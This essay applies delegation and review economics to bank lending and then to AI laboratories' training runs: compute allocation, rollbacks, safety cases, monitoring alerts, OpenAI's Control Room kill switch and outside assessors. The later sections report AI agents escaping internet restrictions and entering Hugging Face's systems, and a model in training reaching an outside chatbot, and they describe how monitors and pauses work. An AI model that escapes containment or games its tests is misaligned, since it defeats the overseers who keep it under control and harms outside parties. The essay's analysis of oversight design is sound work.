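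Larger loans moved in the opposite direction. Before an upgrade, a regional office had to approve them, and afterwards the branch could. Upgraded branches issued more of these loans and gathered more information on them. These gains did not make up for the branch's losses on small loans, but the bank as a whole may have benefited because regional offices had fewer applications to handle.

The extra layer did much less harm in Indian states where more people reported paying bribes for banking services. This is consistent with Aghion and Tirole's model, in which a superior should keep more control when she and her subordinate want different things. A loan officer who takes bribes may know the borrower well, but the bank gains little from giving him more freedom to use that knowledge.

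## Choosing and executing a large training run

A bank can keep lending to other customers while it reviews one loan application. An AI laboratory that delays its largest training run may have no other work ready for the cluster, so it has to count idle chips as a cost of another review. But the laboratory can stop a run partway and keep the unspent money, which a bank can rarely do with a loan.

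### What sets a large run apart

A large training run takes so many of a laboratory's chips that other teams have to wait, whereas an ordinary research project uses a small share and runs alongside hundreds of others. In Bloomberg's *Google’s own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026), the former Google researcher Andrew Dai recalls that the company paused some research projects for about three months in 2024 because of a large training run, and that some people abandoned their work as a result. Whoever approves such a run also suspends other people's projects, whose value is unlikely to appear in the request.

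The largest run need not account for most of a laboratory's computing. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said in Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025) that exploratory research there uses more computing than training the finished model. But a large run commits a great deal of money in one decision, while exploratory spending is spread over many small projects.

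Nobody has to make that decision all at once, because a training job regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model from which it can resume. *BootSeer* (2025), a study of how training jobs start up, lists several reasons why large companies stop them. The training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training data, may jump for no known reason. A new method may not produce quick improvements. A higher-priority job may also need the machines, which stops even a good run.

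### From small experiments to the full run

Laboratories usually test their plans on small models first. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), a team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence reports on six open models with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters. The first stage of training uses most of the computing, so the team made its main decisions about that stage in advance, using small experiments.

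The team used these experiments to fit a rule for how the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the model, should change as models grow. It also had to choose a mix of web text, code, mathematics and other data. It predicted how each mix would score at full size, rather than picking the one that scored best in small trials, and chose a mix with a large share of web text.

The predictions can be accurate. The team trained four of the models, with between 3.7 and 36 billion parameters, on the same 22 trillion tokens (pieces of text) with the same recipe. Their loss curves were nearly identical once put on a common scale. A laboratory with such a curve can predict how a larger run should go and notice early if the run departs from the prediction.

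The four models shared training data, however, so their matching curves do not amount to four independent reviews. If that data lacked some kind of material that the finished model needed, all four models would have the same gap and their curves would still match. Training loss is also weak evidence of whether the finished model will be useful.

Suppose each small test misses 20 per cent of bad projects, as the careful reviewer does in the running example. If the tests failed independently, three of them would miss only 0.8 per cent. But if 15 per cent of bad projects have a flaw in the shared data, or one that appears only at full size, three tests will miss at least 15 per cent. Even a hundred repetitions would miss those projects, though a test built by another team from different data might catch some of them.

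Some problems depend on model size. When the K2 team applied its reinforcement-learning recipe for mathematics to the 0.9-billion-parameter model, the model's outputs lost their variety, and the team had to alternate mathematics with coding. Long training on extended tasks also made the small models prone to getting stuck in repetitive loops. A small experiment can therefore fail for reasons that would not affect the full run, so reviewers also risk wrongly rejecting a project.

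### Google's internal market for chips

Once a team has good results from small experiments, it has to obtain the chips for the full run. David Luan led engineering at OpenAI while it was scaling up its language model GPT-3, and later led Google's work on large language models for a year. In *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, a Latent Space podcast interview, he describes a "credit marketplace" at Google Brain, then one of the company's two main AI laboratories. Researchers received credits and used them to buy chips at a price set by supply and demand. Anyone who wanted to run a giant job had to persuade 19 or 20 colleagues to forgo their own work.

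Luan thinks this is why Google did not build GPT-3 first, although its researchers had invented the underlying technology and it had plenty of chips. He thinks Google should have given half of its chips to Noam Shazeer, a researcher who was already talking about trillion-parameter models in 2017. Luan says OpenAI won because it concentrated on a few big bets. He compares leading research to managing a portfolio, in which the leader gathers people around a few good ideas, moves resources to the ones that work and disbands the teams behind the others.

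If a job needs the credits of 20 particular colleagues, any one of them can block it, just as any one of 20 reviewers in sequence could. Even if each agrees 90 per cent of the time, all 20 will agree only 12 per cent of the time. If the team can instead ask 25 colleagues and needs any 20 of them to agree, it will succeed 97 per cent of the time. The market therefore resembles a unanimity rule most closely when few researchers have credits to spare.

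But a colleague may keep her credits because she prefers her own experiment to a project that will mostly earn somebody else recognition, not because she thinks the giant job is bad. The laboratory then rejects many good projects, as it would with a long sequence of reviewers, but doesn't get the expert scrutiny those reviewers would give the bad ones.

Dai and Anna Goldie, another former Google researcher, both confirmed to Bloomberg that the market used credits and a fluctuating price. Goldie remembers the pooling more fondly than Luan does, describing it as a way to bond and get something done. Colleagues combined their credits and used those of teammates who were asleep or on holiday. That kind of borrowing takes nothing from the lender, but it suits short jobs better than one that runs for months.

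In Bloomberg's reporting, neither Dai nor Goldie blames the market for Google's failure to build GPT-3. That explanation comes only from Luan, who was looking back on a contest his side had won. People rarely give interviews about concentrated bets that failed, so his account cannot show how often such bets succeed. Google also trained PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model, before it merged Brain with DeepMind in 2023, so its researchers could eventually organise a very large training run.

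Since the merger, Google has allocated chips more centrally, which has its own drawbacks. Researchers still share a pool, but Dai says supply is tight whenever the company is training a large model. Many who want more chips now work on short-term questions that might improve the next version of Gemini, Google's main model, because leaders find such requests easier to justify. Goldie, who has since co-founded a company, says she no longer has to ask "10 layers" of management for permission. Google's researchers also compete for chips with outside customers, which now include Anthropic and Meta, according to The Next Web's *Google has sold so much TPU capacity*.

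### Open access at DeepSeek and ranking at OpenAI

Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* that anyone at the company with an idea could use the training cluster at any time without approval. He said that management then allocated resources to ideas that showed promise.

One result was multi-head latent attention, a technique that cuts the memory a model needs to between 5 and 13 per cent of the usual amount. Liang said it began with one young researcher's own interest, and that DeepSeek then formed a team that spent months making it work.

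Any one researcher can go ahead with a small trial because a bad one wastes little, but a months-long project can waste enough to justify a stricter decision.

Open access to the cluster is possible only if trials don't use it up. The Low Down has published a translated transcript of what appears to be Liang's 2026 meeting with investors, though he has not confirmed it. In it he says that exploratory research needs ideas and very few chips, so "there's nothing to allocate". At Ai2, where requests far exceed the GPUs available, researchers would still have to queue if approval were dropped. Liang is describing his own company, and at the 2026 meeting he was speaking to people who were about to invest in it. Accounts from DeepSeek's researchers would be better evidence of how easily they get chips.

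Chen told Core Memory that he and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, review a spreadsheet of about 300 projects every one to two months, rank them and allocate computing power accordingly. If each of them spent a 40-hour week on the review, they would have eight minutes per project. In that time they could probably judge how much a project matters to the company's plans, but not whether its code will run or its data are sound. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, Chen and Pachocki have formal authority over all 300 projects, while the teams keep real authority over most technical choices.

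According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has called allocating its GPUs "pain and suffering", and Chen says researchers try to make backroom deals for them. In The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), a person familiar with the company's research complains that life outside its central teams has become political. Chen rejects this and says long-term, foundational research still gets the majority of computing power. Both could be right, since a laboratory can devote most of its computing power to long-term research and still concentrate it in a few teams.

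A ranking that changes every month or two makes it hard to promise anyone chips for a long project. OpenAI deals with this partly by setting chips aside. According to Chiang's *Decomposing OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning*, Pachocki said in an interview that the company reserves a very large share for its most scalable approaches to general intelligence, even when this is not the most efficient use at the time.

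In 2023, OpenAI promised 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured to a team working on the control of superintelligent AI. Half a dozen sources told Fortune (2024) that the team never received this share and got far less through the regular budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. A promise of computing power is no more credible than a promise not to interfere with subordinates if managers can take the chips back each quarter.

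### Who can change, restart or stop a run

After launch, a run needs many more decisions, and most of them cannot wait for a meeting. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) cites the training of Meta's Llama 3.1, which was interrupted every 2.78 hours on average. At that rate, a 56-day run would have about 480 interruptions. If each restart had to wait an hour for permission, the laboratory would lose 20 days.

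At ByteDance, engineers routinely restart training by hand to change the code. They halt the run immediately for an urgent fix. Less important changes wait until the next failure stops the run or a time limit, such as 24 hours, expires. The company records every change in a database so it can trace what happened and reproduce it.

Engineers have also become more selective about when to intervene. *COPUS* (2026) recounts that PaLM's training had about 20 loss spikes. Each time, the team restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipped the data that had triggered it. The team behind OPT, another large model, lowered the learning rate before restarting. More recent systems roll back automatically for wide spikes but not for narrow ones, which disappear on their own.

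Before relying on the option to stop a training run and roll back, a team should check that it can load its saved checkpoints. *Reversible Foundations* (2026), a report on a 120-billion-parameter model, describes a first run that ended at step 3,009 with a corrupted final checkpoint. The next stage had to resume from step 2,909, which lost 100 steps of work.

Rollbacks also complicate the record of a run. *K2-V2* (2025), about an earlier model in the K2 family, reconstructs a "clean" run by joining the checkpoints that led to the final model, and examines the abandoned branches separately. Its loss curve leaves out the stretches erased by restarts, but its spike count includes the spikes in those stretches. Someone who saw only the clean curve would think the run had gone more smoothly than it did, so an organisation also needs the abandoned branches to judge the executor's work.

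The organisation should also agree beforehand which figure counts as the current result. *Reversible Foundations* recommends averaging the loss over recent steps instead of quoting the lowest value, which comes from a single step and makes the model look better than it is. Otherwise, a team that wants to keep its cluster could cite that lowest value as evidence of progress.

These reports explain what engineers do more clearly than who has the authority to do it. A recent experiment with AI agents is more explicit about authority. In *AutoRL*, Tang, Shi and colleagues (2026) built a system that supervises reinforcement learning while it runs. Four agents watch for problems. When they find one, three others diagnose it separately, then criticise one another's proposals and vote. A final agent, the Orchestrator, can approve, defer or reject the recommendation. It applies approved changes either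 while training continues or by resuming from a checkpoint. Human researchers keep control of the objectives, access to new data and the budget.

In a 14.7-day run, the system recovered from 11 failures, and the share of software tasks the model solved on the first attempt rose from 52 to 65 per cent. In a separate run, the agents made 131 proposals and the system adopted 20, all refinements to the existing recipe. None of the three proposals to redesign the learning rule went into use. On a small model, the system did better than both a fixed recipe and a single general-purpose agent. But it had specialised monitors and tools that the single agent lacked, so the comparison doesn't show that three advisers are better than one.

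The table shows one way a laboratory could divide these decisions between people, according to how much work a mistake would waste. It does not cover safety, where more people should have the right to pause a run.

| Decision | What a mistake can waste | Who could decide |
|---|---|---|
| Restart after a machine failure | Minutes or hours | Automatic system or engineer on duty |
| Roll back, skip data or lower the learning rate | Hours or days | Engineer on duty, who records the reason |
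| Change the data mix or the training method | Weeks | Named leader of the run, after a second opinion |
| Abandon the run or extend its budget | The whole run, or other teams' time | Whoever approved the run |

### What a day of delay costs

Suppose a laboratory has 100,000 accelerators (GPUs or similar chips) and values each at $2 an hour, or $4.8 million a day in total. A three-day review before launch costs the laboratory $14.4 million only if all the chips stand idle throughout. If smaller jobs keep 70 per cent of them busy and are worth the computing time they use, the loss falls to $4.32 million. If the previous large run still needs the cluster, the review delays nothing and wastes no computing time.

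Queues and idle chips are both common. Fortune found chips scarce even inside Nvidia, which designs them. Yet *LiveR* (2026) reports that many clusters have substantial idle capacity, because schedulers leave gaps between jobs and teams reserve more than they use. A cluster can have a long queue and idle chips at once if the waiting jobs are too large for the gaps. This is especially likely when a laboratory is clearing space for a huge run, since it has to keep chips free as smaller jobs finish.

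Hourly prices also leave out the harm from finishing the model late. A laboratory might lose customers or fall behind a competitor even if other jobs fill the whole cluster in the meantime. It can avoid much of the delay by reviewing the plan while the cluster is still busy. A reviewer who first sees the request on the day the chips become free will be under pressure to approve it.

### How the option to stop changes the value of another review

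The running example assumes that a bad project loses everything it can lose. For a training run, the laboratory may notice the problem early and stop. Suppose it detects a bad run with probability *q* after a share *t* of the run, and can use the remaining chips for something else of equal value. The average loss from approving a bad run then falls to a share

1 − *q*(1 − *t*)

of the full loss. If the laboratory detects 80 per cent of bad runs a quarter of the way through, it loses only 40 per cent as much on average.

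A 56-day run on 100,000 accelerators at $2 an hour each costs about $270 million. The table below keeps the proportions of the running example, so a bad run wastes $270 million if nobody stops it, and a good one gains $90 million after costs. The second reviewer sees only the 55 per cent of proposals that the first approves. The last column shows how long the cluster could stand idle during the second review before the delay cost more than the review was worth.

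| When the laboratory detects 80% of bad runs | Average loss from a bad run | Value added by a second reviewer, per proposal | Longest worthwhile delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never stops a run | $270 million | $17.6 million | 6.6 days |
| Halfway through | $162 million | $8.9 million | 3.4 days |
| A quarter of the way through | $108 million | $4.6 million | 1.7 days |
| A tenth of the way through | $76 million | $2.0 million | 0.8 days |

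When the laboratory can stop bad runs a quarter of the way through, the second review is worth about a quarter of what it is worth without that option. A single reviewer with the option produces an average value of $29.7 million per proposal, nearly the $31 million that two reviewers produce without it. If the laboratory could limit the average loss to less than about $51 million, requiring a second approval would reduce the average value, because the good runs it rejected would be worth more than the further losses it prevented.

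The laboratory may also stop good runs by mistake. If it stopped one in ten a quarter of the way through, the single reviewer's average would fall from $29.7 million to $22.6 million, still well above the $13.5 million she would average if the laboratory never stopped a run.

Stopping a run early saves little except electricity unless the laboratory has other work for the chips. The saving also depends on seeing signs of failure in time. A loss curve that departs from the prediction can reveal faulty code in the first week, but a model that trains perfectly and turns out to be useless may show no sign of the problem until the end. A second review before launch is therefore most useful when the reviewer looks for flaws that the loss curve will not reveal.

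The person who can stop the run must also be willing to stop it. A team that has waited months for the cluster will usually find a reason to continue, so before launch the laboratory should write down which result at which checkpoint would end the run.

Early stopping can also make the first reviewer less careful. In the effort-dilution model, a lone reviewer with *k* at 0.8 lets through 20 per cent of bad projects. If the laboratory blames her in proportion to the money lost, and stopping reduces the average loss from a bad run to 40 per cent of the full amount, her *k* falls to 0.32 and she lets through 68 per cent. The average loss per bad proposal then rises from $54 million to about $73 million, so the laboratory is worse off than if it could not stop runs at all. It can avoid this by holding her fully answerable for approving a bad run, even if somebody else stops it early.

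## Safety approval before and during a training run

People who approve a training run for its research value mainly weigh how much computing time it could waste. If the run goes badly, they can stop it and use the chips for something else. Safety reviewers also have to consider harm to people outside the laboratory, which stopping the run would not undo. The risk is greatest in reinforcement learning, where a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores. Many of these tasks involve running code or using other software, so the model can affect other computer systems long before its release.

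In July 2026, during an internal security test at OpenAI, AI agents got around the restrictions on their internet access and entered systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, OpenAI then isolated its research systems more tightly. OpenAI has since published several accounts of how it approves, monitors and stops training.

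To judge any safety approval procedure, it helps to ask whether one person is accountable for the decision, whether the reviewers are independent of the team that wants the run, whether the record shows what work they did, and whether they face consequences for missing a danger.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace safety cases to safety-critical industries and define them in terms of deploying a system. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies them to developing an AI system, which includes training it, as well as to deploying it.

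OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. The word "continuing" implies that runs already under way would need them too. OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and doubted that anyone could yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

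Under the guidelines, as the Indian Express describes them, a developer would use AI agents and human reviewers to clean its training data, and would penalise a model for exploiting flaws in its tests. The developer would track whether the model recognises that it is being tested, and set thresholds at which this recognition would block further work. It would also use partly trained versions of the model to attack the model's containment, so that it could find gaps before a full run.

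The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. They exclude pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the use of a finished model, inside or outside the company. Starting with reinforcement learning is reasonable because a model in pretraining normally has no tools to act with, but a laboratory could commit most of a model's computing budget before the guidelines applied.

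By November the proposal had become a requirement for part of OpenAI's research. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must now have an approved safety case. Raj does not report who approves it. This could be one accountable reviewer, a committee or several people in sequence, and the theory in the earlier sections predicts different levels of care for each.

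The source of the evidence matters as much as the number of approvers. A team that writes its own safety case chooses many of the tests, like the lobbyist in Akkar's model. The approver should therefore see every test the team ran, including those on versions of the AI model that the team later abandoned.

### Advice, decisions and oversight at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company handles models that could cause severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing risk, and the Critical threshold if it creates an unprecedented kind of threat. A High model needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and a Critical model also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

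OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reads one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards. It decides whether the model has crossed a threshold and judges whether the safeguards are good enough, but it can only recommend what to do next. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision.

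The group therefore has more control over how the company classifies a model than over what it does with the model. The classification still matters because a finding of Critical extends safeguards to the training stage. The group's recommendations must also be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

In the running example, a careful reviewer whose decision is final makes the average proposal worth 0.15. If leadership overruled about 13 per cent of her refusals at random, that value would fall to zero. A project she has refused has only an 11 per cent chance of being good. To justify launching it, leadership would need new evidence at least 24 times as likely to turn up for a good project as for a bad one. An adviser can thus be nearly as useful as a reviewer with a veto, but only if leadership rarely overrules her without strong evidence of its own.

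The board committee has firmer power over releases. Peters reported in *Openai independent safety board stop model releases* that since 2024 the committee has had the authority to delay a model's launch over safety concerns. Delaying a launch does not stop the training that comes before it.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into three stages: research, use by employees, and release to the public. The company requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. Its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, so the group's involvement is not compulsory. Training takes place in the research stage, so the first required review comes after a run has produced a model, or at least a version worth using.

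The 2025 framework leaves a similar gap. It mainly covers deployments, though OpenAI will also assess a model partway through development if its forecasts suggest a severe risk at that point. A model that turns out to be more dangerous than forecast could therefore miss this earlier assessment.

| Decision at OpenAI | Review | Who has the final say |
|---|---|---|
| Has the model crossed a risk threshold? | Safety Advisory Group reads the test results | Safety Advisory Group |
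| Are the safeguards good enough to deploy it? | Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation | Company leadership |
| Can it move to the next stage? | Safety review required; the group "may" take part | The company, with no person named |
| Can an agentic research job run? | Approved safety case required | Approver not named |
| Should the company delay a launch? | Leaders brief the board's committee | The committee can order a delay |

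### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Other laboratories publish conditions for stopping. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve companies. Nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both.

Anthropic's policy at the time required specific safeguards for each level of dangerous capability. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) reports that decisions in high-risk cases went up to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of Anthropic's directors.

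Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A reviewer who finds a serious danger therefore cannot stop the work on that finding alone. Somebody must also judge how close the competitors are, and a safety reviewer has no special knowledge of that.

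OpenAI's framework also makes allowance for competition, but more narrowly. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must announce that it is doing so, find that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's.

At Google DeepMind, reaching an alert threshold leads to a response plan, which governance bodies review and approve. Approval is stronger than the advice OpenAI's group gives. *All the lab's AI safety plans* quotes the policy as listing three councils as examples, joined by "and/or". It is therefore unclear whether one council can approve a plan alone and answer for it, or whether all three must approve, in which case each may rely on the other two. All three appear to be internal bodies, so they may be independent of the research team but not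 of the company.

The councils approve the response to a warning but not the training run that produced it. The rules quoted from both companies do not specify who approves the start of a large run or who can halt one at short notice.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped work several times during 2026, which is some evidence of who can stop a run in practice. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI immediately halted research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access, then examined each job before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, and put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August, according to its later post *Path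 to Astra* (2026).

OpenAI began a separate pause on 7 August, when it found that its unreleased model Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reported that the company suspended internal work on Astra until that work met stricter security controls.

Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI should halt further development of a model with Critical cyber capabilities until it has specified suitable safeguards. Some Astra training and testing continued in August because it already met the new requirements. This is consistent with the framework if those requirements amounted to the Critical standard, but the August post does not record who made that judgement.

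The next pause came in September, after a model in training reached an outside chatbot on the 20th through a gap in its internet restrictions. OpenAI suspended certain training, evaluation and other work in which its most capable models used tools, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. The pause lasted until 1 October, and OpenAI added blocks in two independent layers, as the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

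For the cluster of 100,000 accelerators in the previous section, 11 idle days would cost about $53 million. OpenAI has not published its own figure, and it could have used some of the chips for other work. Still, an engineer on duty is unlikely to have the authority to give up that much computing time, so the decision probably came from senior management. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that people could not proceed with their work until their training runs met the requirements, however long that took.

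The pauses show that OpenAI's management was able and willing to stop expensive work, but not whether a safety reviewer could have stopped it against management's wishes. OpenAI has published no case in which the Safety Advisory Group or the board's committee halted a run that leadership wanted to continue. Most of the pauses also followed an incident. The closest example of a refusal before launch is the delay to the largest run, which came after the Hugging Face break-in had made the danger obvious.

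### An alert and a deadline

Pausing for days gives managers time to consult each other, but an agent that has escaped its restrictions may do harm within hours, so in August OpenAI described a rule with deadlines. Automatic detectors monitor the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and tool use. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system detecting a concern.

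If the system finds that the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to prove that the alert is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

In August, the monitoring was compulsory for reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it covered any use with tools. By November, according to Business Today, OpenAI was monitoring all frontier reinforcement-learning runs and evaluations, and employees' use of its coding assistant.

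The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. This is sensible when a pause would cost far less than a breach could. On the illustrative cluster, stopping everything for a day would waste at most $4.8 million. If a breach could cause $1 billion of damage, a day's pause is worthwhile whenever the chance of that breach exceeds about one in 200. However, one false alarm a day that stopped the run for an hour would use up 4 per cent of its time. Monitoring also uses computing power, which OpenAI estimates at roughly 20 per cent of the inference computing it monitors.

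The table compares what happened in the September case with what the August rule required, using the times that Business Today and NDTV reported.

| Step | August rule | September case |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Within 30 minutes after the system picks up a concern | Within 15 minutes |
| Human response | Teams are paged | Review began three minutes later |
| Pause | After 30 more minutes, unless the alert is shown to be false | By hand, about 2.5 hours later |

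The monitor and the first responder were quick, but the pause came about two hours later than the rule would have required. OpenAI explained that the run had not stopped automatically as expected, "leading to confusion around whether it should have been stopped".

The responders seem to have treated the automatic system as another reviewer. They had expected it to stop a dangerous run, so when it did not stop this one, they may have concluded that the run was safe. A reviewer can make the same mistake by taking an earlier signature as evidence of careful work. The delay may also have had other causes, such as responders trying to work out how far the model had got, and OpenAI's published explanation is too short to establish the cause.

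Paging three teams may not have helped, because each could reasonably wait for another to give the order, and the research team had a reason to keep its own run going. OpenAI's September guidelines were closer to a single accountable reviewer. They proposed alerting one person on call and automatically pausing the affected run before it could cause harm. That person would need to know that the decision was theirs, even if someone else could judge the problem better.

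OpenAI also tested its new monitoring by replaying the activity recorded in the Hugging Face incident. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they entered Hugging Face's systems. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI had built the system with that incident in mind, and an unfamiliar kind of escape would be a harder test. Someone would also still have had to act on the alert.

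### Stopping a job from outside it

In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system that can cut off a research job's access to its model. Raj explains that each job gets an identification number when it starts. Whenever the job needs output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room whether that job still has permission. Once somebody orders a stop, Control Room rejects all further requests, and new output stops within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, it blocks every request until it recovers.

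The research team does not have to build a stop button into its own code, so it cannot forget to add one or build one badly. The people who want the run to continue no longer have to carry out the order to end it.

CIOL reports that either a researcher or a monitoring system can order a stop. A job therefore continues only if neither objects, which is the opposite of any-one approval. If two monitors make independent errors, and each detects 80 per cent of real problems and wrongly stops 1 per cent of safe jobs, together they catch 96 per cent of the problems and wrongly stop about 2 per cent of the safe jobs. The extra false stops are worth accepting when a wrongly stopped job can resume from a checkpoint and a missed problem could harm people outside the laboratory.

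The arrangement would work less well if researchers lost status for stopping a colleague's run. According to CIOL, OpenAI has not published how often anyone has used Control Room or how many of the stops were false alarms. With those figures, outsiders could see whether people use their formal power to stop a run.

The 35 seconds start only after a person or an automated system decides to stop the job. In September, making that decision and shutting the run down by hand took about 2.5 hours. A faster switch shortens the shutdown but doesn't help responders who are unsure whether to use it.

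### Outside assessors

On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match Anthropic's pledge to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the terms at length in his newsletter thezvi.

| Assessor | What it examines | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information |
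| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended | Six weeks; cannot publish results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to help monitor and correct training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

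Because the four look for different things, none has much reason to relax and expect another to catch the same problem. But Mowshowitz points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. An assessor with that task could have asked, for example, why the September run continued past the deadline.

He also argues that the terms fall well short of what Altman promised. The engagements are short, the assessors cannot read the company's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits which employees they can talk to. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed made a similar complaint, saying the structure would make it easy for the company to hide things. Their dismissal may have affected their view, but they had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Mowshowitz still welcomes the assessments and thinks OpenAI chose credible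 partners.

Apollo's terms show how outside reviewers can protect their independence without full control over what they publish. OpenAI can ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo may publish information it learns from an employee only if OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it separately. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

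None of the terms Mowshowitz quotes gives an assessor the power to stop a run. The assessors can influence later decisions through what they publish or tell OpenAI, so their work is closer to an audit than to another approval.

OpenAI says the agreements are part of its commitments under the White House Accord, which Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September. According to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, so a company that dropped its auditor would face criticism but no legal penalty.

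### What the law requires

California's law on frontier AI, Senate Bill 53, requires large developers to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk, according to the text quoted in METR's comparison of safety policies. A company that ignores its own published procedure may therefore be breaking the law. But because the company writes the procedure, it still has considerable choice over who reviews what.

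Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. This resembles writing down a stopping rule before a run begins, because the company fixes the next threshold before it knows whether a model will cross it.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets both sets of rules. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with the Californian law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the European code. The Irish company's board oversees the risks for European purposes. The document does not make any individual responsible for a particular run.

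OpenAI's procedures also cover training only to a limited extent. They apply to models that OpenAI has deployed to the public and to some models it uses internally, where the concern is that a model might evade human oversight. Risk assessment "may take place" during development, but the models covered must go through a set of tests before deployment. OpenAI can also seek advice from outside experts, though the procedures do not require it to.

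The rules do improve the written record. When OpenAI accepts a model's remaining risk, it must document its reasons and the conditions that would invalidate them. A later reviewer can check whether any of those conditions has arisen without repeating the whole assessment. If the company applied the same rule to every large training run, the person on call would also know in advance which events should end the run.

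### Who loses by missing a danger

The next table applies the four tests to OpenAI's main arrangements. The entries are inferences from its public documents and the reporting on them, and internal rules may fill some of the gaps.

| Arrangement | One person answerable? | Independent reviewers? | Record of their work? | Cost of a miss to them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Leadership answers for the final decision | Outside the project team perhaps, but inside the company | Yes, its decision and reasons | Not public |
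| Safety case for a research job | Approver not public | Not public | The safety case, but not necessarily the review | Not public |
| Alert rule | No, three teams share it | Partly, since the research team is one of them | Proposed for the agents' actions | Not public |
| Embedded assessors | Each organisation answers for its own findings | Yes, but OpenAI controls access | Some published reports | Mainly reputation |

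OpenAI does best on record-keeping. It documents the Safety Advisory Group's reasoning as well as its decision, and employees can ask for a summary. The group's recommendation stays separate from leadership's decision, so the company can later judge each one. The September guidelines also propose storing agents' transcripts in a form that nobody can alter. These record the model's behaviour, not the responders' work, but an investigator could use them to check what the responders might have noticed and when.

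The last test is the hardest to meet, because serious dangers are rare. In the effort-dilution model, a lone reviewer who stands to lose $40,000 catches 80 per cent of bad projects when 10 per cent of projects are bad. If only 1 per cent of runs are dangerous and nothing else changes, she catches 8 per cent of the dangerous ones. To restore her effort through blame alone, the laboratory would have to raise her personal loss to $400,000, which is more than most employees could afford.

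Instead of punishing failures more heavily, the laboratory can make them more common by planting faulty safety cases and replays of past incidents among the real ones. It would not tell reviewers which are which, and would hold each reviewer responsible for those they miss. If planted cases brought the share of bad ones back to 10 per cent, and missing one counted as much as missing a real danger, the reviewer in the model would again catch 80 per cent of bad cases. OpenAI has already replayed the Hugging Face incident to test its monitoring software. It could use similar replays to find out whether the person on call would stop the run in time.
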